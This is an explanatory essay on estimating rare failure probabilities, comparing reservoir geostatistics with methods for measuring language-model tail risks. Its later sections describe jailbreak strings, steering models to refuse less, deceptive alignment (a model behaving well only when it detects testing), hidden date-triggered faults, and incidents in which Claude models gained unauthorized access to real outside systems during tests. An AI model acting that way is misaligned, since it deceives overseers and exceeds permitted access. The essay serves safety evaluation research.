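If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 100, this is 90.5%, so a tester has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure.

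A clean record does limit how large p can be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Measuring p takes even more trials, because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. Estimating p to within about 10% takes some 100 failures, which means about 100 million trials if p is one in a million.

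Such a rate still matters for a widely used model. If people send it a million requests a day, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once each day.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a company reaches three million trials by asking 300 questions 10,000 times each. If the failure depends mainly on the question, the company has in effect run 300 trials, and the bound on the share of dangerous questions is 1%.

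A reservoir team has even fewer cases to count. With a 100-member ensemble, it can't do better than the 3% bound, and that bound applies to the rock the modellers assumed, which may differ from the real rock. To estimate the probability of anything rarer, the team depends on how its geostatistical model treats extreme values.

### Extreme values that connect

Conditional simulation usually relies on a Gaussian model. The modeller transforms the rock property so that its values follow a normal distribution, then assumes that the values at any group of cells are jointly normal. The means and covariances completely determine that joint distribution. The assumption therefore fixes how often extreme values occur side by side, even though it looks neutral.

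Take two neighbouring cells whose permeabilities, after the transformation, have a correlation of 0.8. In an alternative model, the second cell copies the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets an independent value. Each cell has the same bell curve in both models, and the correlation is 0.8 in both. They differ in the chance that the second cell is as extreme as the first:

| First cell is among the | Second cell too, Gaussian | Second cell too, copying |
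|---|---|---|
| highest 10% | 56% | 82% |
| highest 1% | 38% | 80% |
| highest 0.1% | 26% | 80% |

In the Gaussian model, this chance falls towards zero as the values become more extreme. A fast flow path needs many highly permeable cells in a row, so the difference between the models grows with every cell along the path.

The two are hard to distinguish using ordinary data. A thousand pairs of neighbouring rock samples would include only about ten in which the first sample is among the highest 1%, and about one in which it is among the highest 0.1%. A few wells provide far fewer than a thousand horizontal pairs.

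Journel and Deutsch (1993), in *Entropy and Spatial Disorder*, warned that the Gaussian model could make forecasts too narrow, even though it sounds like a cautious choice because it is the most disordered model possible for a given covariance. Disorder breaks up long paths and barriers, so flow simulations on different realizations can give very similar results and a misleading sense of safety.

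In *To Be or Not to Be Multi-Gaussian?*, Gómez-Hernández and Wen (1998) simulated how long groundwater would take to travel from a hypothetical nuclear waste repository to the surface. They compared a Gaussian model with three alternatives that had the same histogram and covariance but connected their extreme values differently. Travel times in the Gaussian model could be ten times as long as in the others, so a safety study that used the Gaussian model could severely underestimate the chance of an early release.

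Later work made the comparison easier to repeat. According to *Tomogram-based comparison of geostatistical models* (2017), values near the mean connect best in Gaussian fields. The paper changes this with a method that Zinn and Harvey published in 2003. The modeller takes the absolute value of a Gaussian field centred on zero, which turns the well-connected middle values into the lowest ones, and then restores the bell-shaped distribution and the correlation lengths. In the resulting field, low values form continuous barriers. Swapping high and low values produces a field with continuous channels of high values.

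Gaussian methods can still produce channels if modellers use them to place types of rock instead of permeability. *Emergence of non-Fickian transport in truncated pluri-Gaussian permeability fields* (2022) used this approach and lengthened the correlation in the direction of flow. Permeable rock then joined up into fast channels, and dissolved material arrived early. Because the correlation length changed too, the result isolates the effect of connected extremes less cleanly than the repository study does.

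The Gaussian model can still be right for reservoirs whose rock has no channels. But a model can reproduce every measured value and every measured correlation and still give the wrong probability for the worst outcome. The same problem arises when estimating rare failures in language models, and each estimation method relies on a different assumption to deal with it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

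A prompt that yields a harmless answer may still have a small chance of yielding a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A few hundred of these probabilities are much more informative than a few hundred harmless answers, because they show how likely each prompt is to cause a failure.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples:

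1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of, say, 1,000 test prompts.
2. Convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to much smaller shares.

So −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is a p of about 0.02.

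For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They measured how likely two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, including those of ordinary prompts in the middle of the distribution, which were a poor guide to its tail. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

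One fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance that at least one of n prompts produces a harmful answer, with one answer per prompt:

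1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 0.00001 probability of causing a severe failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 63%. A developer who looked only for prompts that are dangerous on their own would find none.

The method assumes that the tail continues as it began and that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 20,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores do not reflect it. The phrase is almost certain to appear among 100,000 later prompts, and the failure rate on the worst prompt would then be 100%, not the forecast 2%. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on future prompts that differed in kind from the test prompts, and their largest extrapolation was by a factor of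 about 1,000.

### Making a failure common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by drawing answers from an altered model that fails much more often. Each failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much the alteration increased its probability:

estimate = average of h × p ÷ q

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the sampled answer in the original model, and q is its probability in the altered one. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time, the altered model gives them 20% of the time, and p/q is the same for every harmful answer. In 1,000 samples from the altered model, about 200 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 200 × 0.0005 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. Drawing 1,000 answers from the original model would usually have produced no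 harmful ones.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests that the models had been trained to refuse. For each request, they compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
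|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged which answers were harmful, and at this scale even its rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would appear to have a harmful answer. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge was usually more accurate than that, but some of the increase may still be false alarms.

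Angell and colleagues altered a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, which made it less likely to refuse. They then needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

They also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. The estimated chance of harm often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimated chance for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The smallest estimates are doubtful, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them. The increases are more credible, since ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings also produced harmful answers sooner.

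Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the original model has a second kind of harmful answer, also with a probability of 0.01%, but the altered model gives it only once in a million answers. The correct total is now 0.02%. In 99.9% of experiments with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate stays near 0.01%. In the rest, a single such answer adds 10 percentage points, making the estimate about 500 times too high. The average over all possible experiments is exactly right, but nearly every experiment gives an estimate of about half the true risk, so repeating the experiment will probably not reveal the error.

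Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method retrains the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, and pushes less hard toward it when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. The method doesn't need examples of the event to start from, which helps when nobody has seen one.

They tested it on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For the rarest events of the simplest type, the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting retraining. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth.

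That is a remarkable result for so few samples. But the researchers chose these models and events because they could establish the true probabilities independently. Nobody has a reference value for the chance that a large agent deletes a company's database, so a user would have to trust that the altered model covers all the ways this could happen.

### Extrapolating from a model's internal numbers

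Harm can also depend on a rare input instead of an unlucky answer. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three tiny models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight sources, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each source and model, and tested methods for estimating them with only 65,536 runs. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

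One group of methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the token. Another avoided the search by splitting the numbers inside the network into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample, then combining every first part with every second part as though they were independent. This turned 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did better overall, and both beat ordinary sampling.

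Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for inputs could become useful. Finding an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate if one treats the function as random. An input that triggers a model's worst behaviour might be just as hard to find.

However, uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme together, as with the neighbouring cells of rock. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and found that the recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The input searches often found nothing and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's earlier comparison had partly hidden these errors because they used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before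 scoring them.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that reaches the rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million, for example, can be split into six stages with a 10% chance each. At each stage, the algorithm keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and replaces the others with random variations of the ones it kept. To generate those variations, it must assume how the internal numbers are distributed. In matched tuning runs, the error score with a normal distribution was typically five times that with a heavier-tailed one. Even with the heavier tails, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a mismatch between the assumed tails and the real ones.

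The new method was more accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally, except in the two-layer model, where it roughly tied. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better error when a failure could kill people. The true values are uncertain too, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

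### What a deliberate search can show

Red teams are testers who look for failures on purpose. They write or optimize prompts until the model misbehaves, rather than sampling prompts at random. One success proves that the failure exists, which a million random trials might not reveal. But as Yang and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how often the failure occurs, because ordinary users might never write the prompt that caused it.

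Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss common ones if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck. A search that finds no failures therefore does not give a 3 ÷ n bound, however many prompts it tried, because those prompts were not a random sample.

The missing frequency matters more for accidents than for attacks. Developers need it to decide which accidental failures to fix first. With attackers, the existence of a failure can be reason enough to act, because they can run the same search as the red team and then use the successful prompt every time. They can also keep retrying. A request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

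### Does disagreement rise on dangerous inputs?

An ensemble would be very useful here if its members disagreed more on the inputs that lead to disaster. There is some reason to expect this, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found more disagreement on specialised text. When they grouped tokens by difficulty, they also found that disagreement shrank more slowly with model size on the difficult tokens, so those tokens account for a growing share of it.

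But text can be difficult or specialised without being dangerous, and a polite request that tricks a model into revealing a password may contain only ordinary words. Ensemble spread can also understate error on clearly unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the car networks.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) also provides direct evidence that models can fail together on an attack. Zou and colleagues optimized strings of characters against small open models and found that the same strings could make other companies' chatbots comply with harmful requests. If a prompt works on every member of an ensemble, the members won't disagree. Newer models resist those particular strings, but the result shows that unusual text doesn't guarantee disagreement.

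Even a real increase in disagreement may be hard to use. Suppose one input in a million is dangerous, and a threshold on disagreement flags half of the dangerous inputs and 1% of the others. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 flagged inputs to find one dangerous one, and would still miss half of the dangerous inputs. That might be worth the effort for a bank transfer or a change to a power grid, but it would not be for ordinary conversation.

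Weather forecasters get quick feedback and have tested large ensembles far more thoroughly. Operational ensembles usually have up to about 100 members. In *Huge Ensembles*, a two-part study from 2024, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues trained 29 neural networks separately and ran each from 256 slightly different starting states of the atmosphere. This produced 7,424 forecasts for each day of the summer of 2023.

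If the rank histogram is flat, 2 ÷ (n + 1) of outcomes should fall outside the range of an n-member ensemble. That is 3.9% for 50 members and 0.027% for 7,424. Forecasters can check this share at thousands of places every day. Mahesh and colleagues found that the 7,424-member ensemble reduced the number of outcomes outside the range and sampled events four standard deviations from its mean.

Adding members therefore helps when the ensemble already represents the main sources of uncertainty and someone can verify the result. Both conditions are harder to meet for language models. All 29 weather networks also learned from the same historical record, which gave them a shared weakness. Nearby places have similar weather on the same day, so even a whole summer contains few independent examples of the most extreme events.

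### Why good average calibration can hide a bad tail

Suppose a system assigns 99% confidence to every answer and is right about 99% of the time. One question in 1,000 is a tail case, such as one about a potentially fatal drug combination, and the system answers only half of these correctly. These cases lower its overall accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice in most tests. A calibration set of 1,000 questions would contain one such case on average, and none 37% of the time.

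If a mistake in a tail case does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, ordinary mistakes contribute about 0.01 units of harm per question, and tail cases contribute 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 5 units. More than 99% of the expected harm then comes from cases that barely affect the average. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, since its guarantee also holds on average over all cases.

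Common scores also change very little when a forecaster misjudges a very small probability. If an event has a true probability of one in 1,000 and a forecaster says one in a million, the expected Brier score worsens by only about 0.000001, although the forecaster has understated the risk a thousandfold. Wu and Hilton therefore used a score that depends on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability. Calculating such a score requires the true probability, which nobody knows for real disasters.

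The practical answer is to test severe cases separately and to collect many more of them than would turn up by chance. A hospital could assemble 1,000 dangerous drug combinations and measure the AI's error rate on those alone. It would still have to estimate how often those combinations occur in practice. This method works only for dangers that someone has already thought of.

### When the tests never include the trigger

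Some failures happen only under a particular condition. The overall rate is then

failure rate = probability of the condition × probability of failure under it

Clean tests limit this rate only if the condition sometimes occurs in the tests. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden fault that appears only after a certain date. The team runs a million tests before that date, and all are clean. These tests would have been clean with or without the fault, so the chance of a fault is still 5%. If the condition had occurred in about one in every 1,000 tests and always caused a failure, 3,000 clean tests would have reduced the 5% to about 0.3%.

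The absence of testing might itself trigger a failure. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. They suggest building a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real-world input some small probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under that distribution. The distribution would then include, at low probability, the triggering conditions that tests lack. This is a sensible goal, but far beyond making such estimates for tiny models that predict a single token.

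A serious failure can depend on a single condition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases.

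Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from unrelated tests. An initial filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

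Four in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, is not very meaningful as a failure rate. The important rate is how often Claude broke into real systems when it had internet access and believed it had none, and most kinds of transcript in the search provide no evidence of that. Adding a hundred million transcripts from ordinary tests would lower the apparent rate without making the model any safer.

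The search could also miss incidents. If it had only a 50% chance of detecting each one, it would still find all four about 6% of the time. Finding all four is therefore weak evidence that it would find nearly everything, especially since Anthropic already knew about them. The large search is still reassuring about obvious incidents of the same kind, because it was well suited to finding them.

The same difficulty affects broader claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It distinguishes misalignment that would appear in most situations from misalignment that depends on context, and claims that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment of the second kind is low. But it lists as limitations that such misalignment may be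 harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

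Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Their reason for agreeing is a different kind of evidence from a clean record, because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe can't cause one even under conditions that nobody has tested. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on measuring capabilities correctly. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
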